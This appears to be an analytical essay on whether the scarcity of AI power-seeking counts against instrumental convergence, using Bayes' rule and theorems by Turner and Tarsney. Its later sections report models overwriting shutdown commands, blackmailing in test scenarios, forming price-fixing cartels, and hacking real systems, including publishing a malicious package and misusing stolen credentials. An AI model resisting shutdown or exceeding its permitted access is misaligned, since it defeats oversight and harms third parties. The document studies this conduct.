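# How much the absence of AI power-seeking tells us about instrumental convergence

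## Instrumental convergence, the missing behaviour and Bayes' rule

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some means, such as power, resources and survival, serve so many goals that many different agents will pursue them. An agent is anything that chooses its actions to achieve a goal, such as a person, a firm or some AI systems. The thesis matters to people who worry about advanced AI because it would let them predict some of a machine's behaviour without knowing its goals. If staying switched on helps with nearly any goal, then a capable enough machine will tend to resist shutdown, whether its goal is to cure a disease or to count grains of sand.

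The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the idea its first full statement in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), a paper that appeared in a conference volume the following year. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show a number of "drives": to improve themselves, to protect their goals from modification, to protect themselves from harm, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently. By "drives" he meant tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016), he reduced the argument to a single example. A machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play chess once somebody turns it off. He reported that his nine-year-old nephew understood this logic easily, although very smart people continued to dispute it.

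The standard wording comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that having certain things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. A final goal is one that the agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one that it wants for what it leads to. Bostrom's everyday example is filing a tax return. A violinist and a bookmaker may want quite different things from life, but both do well to file one, because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of almost anything else they want. Bostrom uses the example to warn against Omohundro's term "drive", which suggests that agents have an inner urge to pursue these things, when the argument assumes only that they work out which means serve their ends.

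Bostrom's argument about survival starts with an agent whose final goal reaches some way into the future. If the agent is still around later, it can often act then to make success more likely, so it has a reason now to protect its survival, even if it places no value on its own existence. Similarly, an agent that keeps its present goals is more likely to act on them in future, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from altering them. Bostrom allowed for exceptions. An agent might rewrite its own goals so that others could trust it to keep a bargain, and software that can copy itself at will may have little reason to care whether one particular copy survives.

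Neither man emphasised power itself. Tarsney (2025) observes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that later writers made it central. That step is natural, since survival, resources and information all make an agent more able to get what it wants. Here, power-seeking by an AI system means acting to gain or keep resources, influence or freedom from shutdown beyond what the task and its overseers allow. Renting a server because a user asked for one is not power-seeking, but copying itself to another server so that nobody can replace it is.

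The words "wide range", "likely" and "many" in the classic wording leave room for agents that want no power. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, mention the limiting case of an agent whose goal is to do nothing. What would help an agent can also differ from what it will do, which is one reason why Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits the thesis into three versions of increasing strength. Because the thesis is about tendencies, one well-behaved machine, or even a hundred, cannot refute it outright. Such evidence can only make it less probable, and the question is by how much.

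### The absence, and four explanations of it

Current AI models show little spontaneous power-seeking, that is, power-seeking that no prompt, role or test scenario asks for or strongly suggests. People disagree over what this proves.

Any claim that AI systems have shown little power-seeking has to account for an incident in July 2026. Cotra (2026), one of the outside investigators, reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that about 700 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart worked together during a test to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. She considers the episode far more severe than any publicly documented before it, but it has not ended the dispute over instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Arepo (2026) objects to how AI safety writers have used the concept, including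 in their accounts of this attack, and suspects that its definition was always too unclear to yield real predictions. A defender can answer that Bostrom was mainly describing a hypothetical superintelligence that reasons far better than any human, and that the behaviour of today's models was never meant to be a test of the thesis.

That answer relies on one explanation of the absence. There are at least four.

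According to the capability explanation, a current model that sought power would fail to get it or soon lose it. Bostrom expected his instrumental convergence thesis to predict behaviour better as agents became more intelligent, because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would serve its goals.

The horizon explanation is that a model's tasks end before power becomes useful. A model doesn't need to build up influence to correct a spreadsheet by five o'clock, and Bostrom's argument that an agent has reason to preserve itself starts from a goal that "extends some way into the future".

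The training explanation is that developers successfully trained the model not to seek power. Omohundro's claim allows for this, because it covers only drives that nobody has "explicitly counteracted".

The goal-structure explanation is that the model does not plan towards lasting outcomes in the world, so it has no goal that power would help it reach. Bales and colleagues point out that the instrumental convergence thesis assumes AI systems have goals of some kind, and they think this assumption deserves more scrutiny than it has had.

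Each of these explanations has some independent support and some weakness. Tarsney supports the capability explanation with a proof that, in many situations, an agent's options can't be ranked by power without knowing something about its final goals, so the thesis makes no prediction there. He argues that the thesis is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which means it is least informative about models with no such chance. He is more guarded about training. In his reconstruction, the usual argument for catastrophic risk includes the premise that developers can hardly be very confident, before they first deploy a new agent, that they have trained a default tendency out of it. He leaves open how hard that will turn out to be. Tarsney also addressed goal structure, writing in 2025 that language models were not particularly agentic on their own, but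 that people can embed one in a larger system that takes an objective, has the model draw up a plan, and carries out the plan. The more of today's AI work runs through such systems, the less the nature of the model alone can support the goal-structure explanation.

Any number of the four explanations can be true at once. Suppose a coding assistant would fail at any serious bid for power, finishes its work in an hour, has had months of training in accepting correction, and has no aim that outlasts the job. Any one of these would be enough to keep it from seeking power. Proof that the training worked would not show that the assistant was capable of a takeover, or that it had long-range goals for the training to restrain.

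The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* shows why several of these explanations can hold at once. Carlsmith argues that an AI system could rationally try to take over only if it had a capacity for planning in pursuit of goals, motives with the right structure, and incentives that favour the attempt, including at least some realistic chance of success. Rational power-seeking requires all three, so lacking any one is enough to prevent it, and a system may lack more than one.

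### Bayes' rule and the silent alarm

How much a missing behaviour should change anyone's mind is a question for probability theory. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, which are the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false: a credence of 75% is odds of 3 to 1, and a credence of 50% is even odds. Write H for the hypothesis and E for the observation, and read P(E | H) as the probability of E if H is true. Bayes' rule in odds form is then

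P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = P(H) / P(not-H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)

or, in words, the odds after the observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The rule follows in two steps from the definition of conditional probability. P(H | E) equals P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E), the same formula holds with not-H in place of H, and when one divides the first equation by the second, P(E) cancels.

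The likelihood ratio is also useful on its own, without anyone's prior odds. According to what philosophers of science call the Law of Likelihood, an observation favours one hypothesis over another exactly when it is more probable under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. Two people with very different priors can therefore agree on how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. It also follows that an observation can count against a hypothesis under which it was very probable. If E has a probability of 90% under H and 99% under its rival, then E counts slightly against H.

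Suppose a smoke alarm sounds in 60% of fires and stays silent on 99% of nights without one. A woman wakes, sees a glow under the kitchen door, and thinks it is about as likely to be a fire as a lamp somebody left on, so her odds of a fire are 1:1. The alarm is silent. Silence has a probability of 0.40 if there is a fire and 0.99 if there is none, so its likelihood ratio is 0.40/0.99, or about 0.4. Her odds of a fire drop to about 0.4:1, which is a credence of roughly 29%. This is a real drop, but a fire is still likely enough that she should get up and look.

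If the alarm had sounded, the ratio would have been 0.60/0.01, or 60, and her credence would have risen to 98%. The sound would have been strong evidence of a fire, while silence is only modest evidence against one, because this alarm almost never sounds without a fire but misses four fires in ten. The more reliably a cause produces a sign, the more the sign's absence counts against that cause. If the alarm caught 95% of fires with the same rate of false alarms, the ratio for silence would be about 0.05 and her credence would fall to 5%.

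If hearing the alarm would raise the woman's credence, hearing nothing has to lower it. Before she listens, her credence of 50% is already an average of the 98% she would reach on hearing the alarm and the 29% she would reach on hearing nothing, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. We therefore can't treat a missing sign as neutral whenever we like, let alone as evidence for the cause.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* illustrates the point with a case from February 1942. The California politician Earl Warren told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because it convinced him that saboteurs were biding their time. Yudkowsky grants that a secret network might hold back, but an absence of sabotage is still more likely if there is no network, so it was evidence against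 Warren's fear, though perhaps not strong evidence. It would be the same mistake to treat the good behaviour of AI models, taken by itself, as a sign that they are waiting for their chance. Yudkowsky adds that absence can be weak evidence. Fossils form so rarely that one gap in the record does little to weaken a theory that other fossils already support.

Now suppose the alarm's battery may be flat, in which case the alarm stays silent whether or not the house is burning. If the woman thinks the battery is as likely to be flat as charged, the probability of silence is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.70 given a fire, and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.995 given no fire. The likelihood ratio rises from 0.4 to 0.7, so silence lowers her probability of a fire from 50% to only about 41%. If she is 90% sure that the battery is flat, the ratio is 0.94 and she ends at 48%. If she is certain, the ratio is exactly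 1 and she learns nothing from the silence. The ratio never rises above 1, so silence is never evidence of fire, however likely the battery is to be flat.

She could press the test button. If the alarm beeps, the battery is good, and the ratio for silence returns to 0.4 as long as nothing else is wrong with the alarm. If someone has painted over the sensor, a good battery won't change what the alarm can detect.

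For AI models, instrumental convergence corresponds to the fire, and the scarcity of spontaneous power-seeking corresponds to the alarm's silence. The flat battery corresponds to a barrier, meaning a condition that would prevent power-seeking in current models even if the thesis were true of agents in general. The two probabilities are harder to estimate for AI. A manufacturer can burn a few hundred test rooms and count how often the alarm sounds, but nobody has a record of past worlds, some with instrumental convergence and some without, in which to count how often power-seeking was scarce. People have to judge the probabilities, and their judgements differ. How far should the absence of power-seeking lower credence in instrumental convergence when low capability, short tasks, training and the wrong kind of goals may all be preventing such behaviour at once?

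## What the thesis claims, and which explanations leave it standing

Thorstad distinguishes three versions of the thesis, the first two of which separate claims that Bostrom joined with the word "implying". Goal Realization is the claim that power would help achieve a wide range of goals, and Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.

Thorstad explains the difference with a bank robbery. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most agents we know have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others to advance one.

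His third claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded. Thorstad pursues money in that he hopes to collect his salary every month. Far fewer people would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity, partly because most people find the prospect unappealing. He argues that the case for an AI catastrophe needs this strongest claim, but many writers define instrumental convergence as Goal Realization and then assume the stronger claims.

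The good behaviour of current models bears directly on Goal Pursuit, which is a claim about behaviour. It is little evidence against Goal Realization, just as the rarity of bank robbers does not suggest that money is useless. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit can never be more probable than Goal Pursuit, because an agent that tries to disempower humanity is pursuing power.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

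*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) provides the best-known mathematical support for the thesis. It uses Markov decision processes, simple models in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and each action leads to a next state with a fixed probability. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward over time as possible. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An agent with γ near 0 looks only one step ahead, while an agent with γ near 1 values later rewards almost as much as immediate ones.

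The power of a state s is then, roughly, how well an agent could do from there on average across many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the best discounted total that the agent can collect from s, R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which it can't control, and E is the average over reward functions. The fraction in front keeps power finite as γ approaches 1. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. A state from which the agent can move to either of two others and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

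The proof works by swapping rewards between states. Suppose a very patient agent can end up shut down, in room A or in room B, and these three endings are worth 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Shutdown is best in two of the six possible orders. In each of those two, swapping shutdown's reward with either room's makes that room best instead, which gives the other four orders. With a thousand rooms, shutdown would be best in only one order in 1,001.

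If one action leaves open a relabelled copy of everything another action leaves open, and possibly more, then the first action is at least as good as the second for at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function. This holds under some conditions on how the states connect. In Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost ends the game in a single final state, while staying alive keeps thousands of others within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most look nothing like the game's own score. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) suggest in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that dying at once is best for perhaps only one reward function in a million.

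This is close to a proof of Goal Realization for one class of environments, but even there, seeking power is not always optimal. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to a state with three possible destinations, and another leads more directly to two of the three. The state with three destinations gives the agent more power, but going there is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour.

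The behaviour of trained models can hardly count against a theorem, which follows from its assumptions however the models behave. Well-behaved models can show only that the assumptions don't fit them. Similarly, a surveyor who finds that the angles of a huge triangle on the Earth's surface add up to more than 180 degrees has shown that the surface isn't flat, without refuting plane geometry. Turner and colleagues said at the outset that the fit was loose, because learned policies are rarely optimal and agents in most real tasks see only part of their environment. They also warned that nothing in the paper proves that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

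Later work tried to narrow the gap. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) considered all the goals an agent could have learned from the same training. They argued that, under simplifying assumptions, an agent with one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. *The Veto Variable* (2026), though favorable to these results, still leaves open whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as undesirable at all.

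In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner calls his own two theorem papers "irrelevant counting arguments". In modern reinforcement learning, he argues, reward is a number that controls how strongly each update changes the network, and nothing guarantees that the trained network will try to collect it. He also quotes Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's point that almost all functions that fit a network's training examples give wrong answers on new ones, yet networks trained on four-digit addition do learn to add. Training does not pick at random from the possible functions, so the share of functions with some property is a poor guide to whether training will produce one with that property.

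Thorstad reaches a similar conclusion by changing the environment. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that an agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If real agents would go there, the danger has an easy fix. If they would ignore the number of states because the states are all much the same, then that number was never a good guide to behaviour. In both cases, the theorem lends little support to Goal Pursuit. Good behaviour by current models therefore does not count against the theorem, but the theorem cannot be used to defend Goal Pursuit against that evidence.

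### Why convergence predicts little about weak agents

Tarsney avoids some of these assumptions by working with decision trees, in which an agent's choices and chance events together determine the outcome. At any point, the agent can bring about some set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. In his simplest definition, one branch gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other offers and at least one more. An agent that maximises expected utility and has randomly generated goals is then more likely to take the more powerful branch.

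Real choices are rarely like that, because most of them open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney's proof that no complete ranking exists relies on this kind of trade-off. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One branch lets the agent rule out any single outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise any single outcome to a probability of 25%, with about 8% for each of the rest. An agent that would be happy with anything except one disaster should take the first branch, because it can then rule the disaster out. An agent that wants one particular outcome should take the second, because 25% is better than 11%. So neither branch gives more power in a sense that predicts which one an agent will choose.

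Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, removes the trade-off. An agent with it can avoid its disaster and get its favourite outcome, so no expected utility maximiser would prefer any other position. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because a small change in the available lotteries changes expected utility only slightly. But Tarsney thinks convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what agents will do in a world of many rivals, where a bid for power carries great risks and rules out a quiet private life.

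Current models are in the weak position. A coding agent, for example, might at best be able to take over a spare server for an afternoon, at the risk that its developers would notice and retrain it. Some goals would favour the attempt and others would not, so an agent that leaves the server alone does not contradict the thesis. But if the thesis makes no prediction about weak agents, a weak agent that does take over the server provides little support for it.

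### What rational power-seeking requires

Tarsney's agents maximise expected utility by definition, but actual AI systems may not. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith explains his three requirements for rational power-seeking in more detail.

The agency conditions require more than an ability to plan. The system's plans must drive its behaviour, whereas a language model might write a decent business plan on request without choosing its words for their effects. The system must also stick to a plan long enough to carry it out, and it must consider plans that involve gaining power. People fetching a coffee usually fail that last condition, because they don't consider taking over the world to make sure they get it.

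The motivation conditions are that the system cares at least a little about outcomes in the world, and that it cares about them far enough ahead to have time to gain power and use it. The incentive conditions concern how the system's best power-seeking option compares with its best harmless one. That depends on how good the harmless option is, how much the system would value success, how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, how likely success is, and how bad failure would be.

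Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI risk makes this comparison look easier than it is by imagining an AI that can take over the world almost effortlessly. Suppose that an AI values its best harmless option at 80, a successful takeover at 81 and a failed one at 0, and has no objection to the means. If success is certain, takeover is better by one point. If the chance of success is 98%, takeover is worth 0.98 × 81, or about 79, and the harmless option is better. A slight benefit from power is enough to motivate a bid for it only when the bid is almost sure to work. Otherwise the choice depends on the details, and *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* gives an example. A person who wants to spend the week with their family, and also wants one paperclip to exist, will not leave home for a month of hacking and nanotechnology to make extra sure of the paperclip.

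In 2025, Carlsmith thought that existing AI agents planned, acted on their plans, stuck to them and cared about outcomes, at least weakly. He found it harder to judge whether they considered power-seeking plans or looked far enough ahead. He thought it was much less clear whether incentives would favour power-seeking by default, even for superintelligent agents.

### A conditional and a forecast

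Carlsmith's conditions show that Goal Pursuit can be read in two ways. On the conditional reading, agents will probably seek power if they plan for lasting outcomes and are capable enough to see how power would help them. On the forecast reading, the AI systems that people build will probably seek power. The conditional reading is like the claim that salt dissolves in water, which is true even of salt in a sealed jar. The forecast reading is like predicting that the salt in that jar will have dissolved by Friday, which also depends on whether anyone adds water.

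An explanation for the absence of power-seeking excuses a claim if the claim gives us no reason to expect power-seeking where the explanation holds. It undercuts the claim if the explanation being true is a reason to doubt the claim. The same explanation can excuse the conditional and undercut the forecast.

**Low capability.** A model may be too weak to notice a route to power, too erratic to follow it, or well enough informed to realise that an attempt would fail. Neither reading of Goal Pursuit leads us to expect power-seeking from such a model, so its absence is not evidence against either reading. This explanation will stop applying as models improve.

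It also assumes that greater ability will make power-seeking more likely, which Thorstad doubts. He cites a story by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about a superintelligent machine that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours so that it can test its drugs. Thorstad described this plan to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which he considered far from the best model, and it refused on moral grounds. If models get better at understanding what people want as they get better at planning, a more capable model might be less likely to act against people's wishes. However, a refusal in conversation is weak evidence of what an agent would do if it had the means to carry out such a plan and a task that depended on it.

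**Short horizons.** Gaining power takes time or resources now and helps later. Suppose a coding agent could spend 20 minutes breaking into extra computers, doing no other work, and then work twice as fast. The break-in would make it finish a half-hour task five minutes later and an hour-long task ten minutes sooner. It would save time only on tasks that normally take more than 40 minutes. The same thing happens in Turner's mathematics. When γ is 0, the agent considers only the next state, and if rewards are independent random numbers, the branch with more options further on is no more likely to be optimal than the branch with fewer.

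If AI systems don't seek power because their horizons are short, the absence of power-seeking is therefore no evidence against the conditional reading. How short horizons affect the forecast depends on what people will ask AI systems to do. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial case for systems that care about the unlimited future, and he thinks many useful tasks are too short to make large-scale power-seeking worthwhile. But he expects people to want help with growing a company over five years or managing a retirement fund. A model can also care about times well beyond the end of its task. For example, if training teaches it to avoid harm, it may come to care about harm in the distant future, whether or not its developers intended that.

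"Developers trained the model not to seek power" can describe two different histories. In one, a coding model learns that acquiring extra permissions helps it finish tasks, and its developers then penalise the behaviour until it stops. In the other, the model never learns the behaviour. The finished models may behave identically, but their histories bear on the thesis differently.

Suppressing an existing tendency to seek power fits the conditional reading well, because Omohundro predicted a tendency that developers would have to counteract. Suppression weakens the forecast for as long as it works and developers keep it up. People disagree about whether it would hold in a much more capable system. One worry is that an AI with a firm rule against lying would find some manoeuvre that its internal definition of lying doesn't cover. Carlsmith thinks this may be manageable if developers can instil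 a long list of such rules, including one against taking over.

If training never created the tendency to seek power, what that shows depends on the kind of agent it produced. A model counts against both readings if it plans for lasting outcomes, can see how power would help, and still has no inclination to seek it before anyone has trained it not to. Thorstad thinks such a model is quite possible. He points out that he could help an old lady across the street or rob her, and he denies that he prefers helping merely by luck, as if his upbringing could just as easily have given him the opposite values. An AI with a decent capacity for moral learning might likewise acquire scruples as it acquires its goals.

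Tarsney considers a similar possibility, an AI with a basic aversion to seeking power. He replies that if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, we should think an aversion to power no more likely than an attraction to it. This is a fair answer for such agents, but it's less persuasive for models whose developers choose the training data and reward restraint.

Researchers can test a model at successive stages of training to tell the two histories apart. The early evidence is mixed. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) reports that one model's rate of instrumental behaviour rose early in reinforcement learning and then fell below its starting level.

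**Goal structure.** The remaining explanation is that models don't plan towards lasting outcomes, and their training gives some reason to believe it. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. Each update improves the prediction of one token given the tokens before it, which are fixed. The model's output doesn't change the text, so pretraining never reinforces writing a simpler sentence now to make the next paragraph easier to predict.

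In that sense, pretraining makes models blind to consequences, and so does fine-tuning them to imitate example answers. A model trained this way may still write convincing lines for a power-hungry character, because power-hungry people appear in its data. But it has no incentive of its own to acquire computers to predict better.

Reinforcement learning lacks this blindness. The model attempts a task, and training strengthens the actions that contributed to success, including early steps that were useful only for what they made possible later. An agent that starts a long job by securing access to a server is more likely to finish it, so training reinforces securing access. Longer tasks and more varied problems give training more opportunity to produce a general habit of acquiring useful means first. If this argument is right, consequence-blindness should fade as developers devote more of their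 computing power to reinforcement learning on long tasks.

It is uncertain how much of a model's helpful, decent behaviour reinforcement learning will wear away. Pretraining comes first and shapes a great deal of what a model does, and such behaviour rarely interferes with solving a mathematics problem, so reinforcement learning may not remove it. Turner also argues that strengthening useful actions need not produce a system that wants reward or anything else. But he limits his optimism to pretraining with light reinforcement from human feedback. When a reader asked about very long training on varied tasks with rewards for outcomes, he agreed that it could be a very bad idea, because training for agency might well produce it.

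In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, Turner distinguishes instrumental convergence, which is a claim about most goals, from a claim about most plans. The second claim is that nearly every way of achieving something very hard, such as a major scientific advance, involves dangerous behaviour. People sometimes infer the second claim from the first. If the second were true, a system with no lasting goals of its own might still use dangerous means because a user had asked for the advance. Turner thinks the second claim also needs assumptions about how the AI makes decisions, so the difficulty of a task alone doesn't show that an AI would behave dangerously in doing it.

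The AI researcher Steven Byrnes expects future AI to differ more from today's. In *Foom & Doom 2* he argues that today's language models get their competence largely from imitation, whereas the "brain-like" AI he expects to follow will get its competence entirely from reinforcement learning. He concludes, in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, that a future superintelligence would differ systematically from language models. When an imagined optimist objects that Byrnes therefore has no evidence, he replies that the optimist has none either. If he is right, the good behaviour of language models provides almost no evidence about the conditional reading. It must be somewhat more relevant to the forecast, because language models are the systems people have chosen to build.

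Byrnes treats the goal structure of current models as a passing stage. Suppose instead that it lasts, and developers build ever more capable systems that answer questions, write software and run laboratories but never plan for lasting outcomes of their own. That would be strong evidence against the forecast that the systems people build will seek power. It would not count against the conditional reading, since nobody would have built the kind of agent it describes. But the conditional reading would be somewhat less interesting. Bostrom wrote of "many intelligent agents", and if the most capable systems don't fit his description, the thesis is true of a kind of agent that will rarely exist.

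| Explanation of the absence | Conditional reading | Forecast reading |
|---|---|---|
| Low capability | Excused | Excused until models are capable enough |
| Short horizons | Excused | Excused if horizons will lengthen, undercut if they stay short |
| Training suppressed an existing tendency | Supported | Undercut for as long as suppression works |
| Training never created the tendency, in models that plan for lasting outcomes | Undercut | Undercut |
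| Models do not yet plan for lasting outcomes | Excused | Excused for now |
| Models never will plan for lasting outcomes | Excused | Undercut |

The conditional reading is easier to defend, but anyone deciding how much to fear AI needs the forecast. A defender who responds to well-behaved models by falling back on the conditional reading can't warn of power-seeking machines on that basis alone. They also need a reason to expect that people will build agents that plan for lasting outcomes, such as the commercial demand that Carlsmith describes or the spread of reinforcement learning on long tasks.

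## What has and has not been observed in current models

The statement that AI systems do not seek power combines at least four claims. The first is that no system has taken over. The second is that no system has made a serious attempt, with a real chance of winning lasting control over people. The third is that no system has made a botched attempt, for example by copying itself to a rented server and then running out of credit. The fourth is that no system has shown any sign of reasoning about how to gain power, whether or not it acted on the idea. Low capability explains the lack of takeovers much better than the lack of botched attempts, since a weak model can still try and fail.

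As far as anyone knows, no AI has taken over or seriously tried to. But models have written out plans for gaining power in many tests, and in 2026 several of them broke into other people's computers. Whether this amounts to failed power-seeking depends partly on how strongly the situation suggested it. A model that commits blackmail in a scenario written to bring out blackmail may be playing a role, and might not blackmail anyone when given an ordinary inbox.

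### Tests that invite power-seeking

Two of the best-known tests date from 2025. In a test of shutdown resistance, models working through a series of maths problems received an instruction to shut themselves down. They sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even after explicit instructions not to. In a test of what its designers called agentic misalignment, a model read fictional company emails, learned that an employee was having an affair, and blackmailed the employee. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and they take the risk seriously. But *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), their review of these and similar experiments, found the methods too loose to support "strong claims either way" about whether current systems scheme.

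Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, would learn to sign in sentences. After watching recordings, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. Summerfield and colleagues argue that studies of AI scheming have the same weaknesses, because they rely on striking anecdotes, lack control conditions and have no clear theory of what would count as scheming. In one experiment, researchers instructed a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and then let it discover that its developers wanted something else. A model that responds by disabling an oversight mechanism may be seeking power, or it may be following the instruction literally.

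This criticism is weaker against the shutdown test, because nothing about a list of maths problems suggests that survival matters. But the result still has two possible explanations. The model may keep itself running because it has to be running to solve the remaining problems, which is Bostrom's argument on a small scale. Or training may have left it with a habit of finishing whatever it starts and removing obstacles. Experimenters could help separate these explanations by adding a control condition in which they tell the model that another copy will solve the remaining problems if it shuts down. A model that resisted only as a means to solving the problems would then have no reason to resist, while one with a habit of finishing might still do so.

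Business simulations come closer to ordinary work. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) describes tests in which models run a simulated business. Andon Labs had earlier reported deceptive and power-seeking behaviour by three Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. It considered the later Opus 4.8 an improvement and Fable 5 a step back. According to the news site NeuronFeed, Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer to control prices, and it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap this large would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally prone to collude. Still, the plan for the competitor shows that a model can work out how market power serves a profit goal, and act on it in a game where the goal is profit.

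### One model followed through its training

Alparslan and colleagues tested OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model whose developers published checkpoints, or copies saved during training. They gave the same 76 tasks to 16 checkpoints: one taken after the model had learned to imitate example answers, one after training on preferences between answers, 13 during reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and the final release. The tasks covered six kinds of behaviour, including evading shutdown, hacking, running copies of itself and appearing aligned for strategic reasons. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1, and any answer scoring at least 0.5 counted as instrumental.

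| Checkpoint | Answers counted as instrumental | 95% interval | Agreement with a second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% | 75.0% |
| After preference training | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% | 64.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% | 55.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% | 77.6% |
| Final release | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% | 88.2% |

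Between the first checkpoint and the last, the model stopped giving instrumental answers on 13 tasks and started giving them on three. The p-value for the overall fall in scores is 0.015 in the abstract and 0.009 in the body, apparently for the same test, though both are below the usual threshold of 0.05. A larger model's score from the same family fell from 35.5% to 22.4% between the same two stages, but nobody has tested the checkpoints in between.

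The second judge, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 69% of answers on average, least at the peak and most at the end. Gemini seems to have flagged almost no answers as instrumental at any stage, which would explain this pattern more simply than Alparslan and colleagues' suggestion that the final answers may be easier to classify. The judges would then disagree almost only on the answers that GPT-4o flagged, so the instrumental rate and the agreement rate would add up to about 100%. They add up to exactly 100% at the first checkpoint, at step 800 and at the final release, and come close at the other two stages in the table. At the first and last checkpoints, the average gap between the two judges' scores also equals GPT-4o's average score, as it would if Gemini had given every answer a zero. The rise and fall in the instrumental rate may be real, but they depend on GPT-4o's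 judgement.

The prompts also strongly invite the kind of reasoning being measured. In one, the model is organising a climate conference that sceptics may disrupt, and the user asks for its plans, including steps that humans might not immediately notice. The model only has to write an answer and has no tools to carry out a plan. So the study measures how readily a model writes down such reasoning when a scenario encourages it. As Alparslan and colleagues acknowledge, a lower score could mean that the model reasons this way less often or that it expresses the reasoning less often.

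### What models did that no test designer intended

In the summer of 2026, models took actions against real organisations that no test designer had planned. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine test of hacking ability in which AI agents had open internet access and some safety filters were off. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes the institute's technical paper as saying that in 122 attempts at two challenges, AISI found 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet, all apparently unsuccessful and harmless. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, adds that seven models took part, and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Lagonsin describes the worst case as an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting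 incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs.

A separate assessment by Anthropic covers four incidents in which its models got into real systems during hacking exercises. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve secret data from a fictional target. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 set out to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. It needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get the email address. To buy a number, it tried to use other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free disposable email service, opened an account and published three versions of the package. Fifteen systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials leaked from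 one of them to enter a security company's database.

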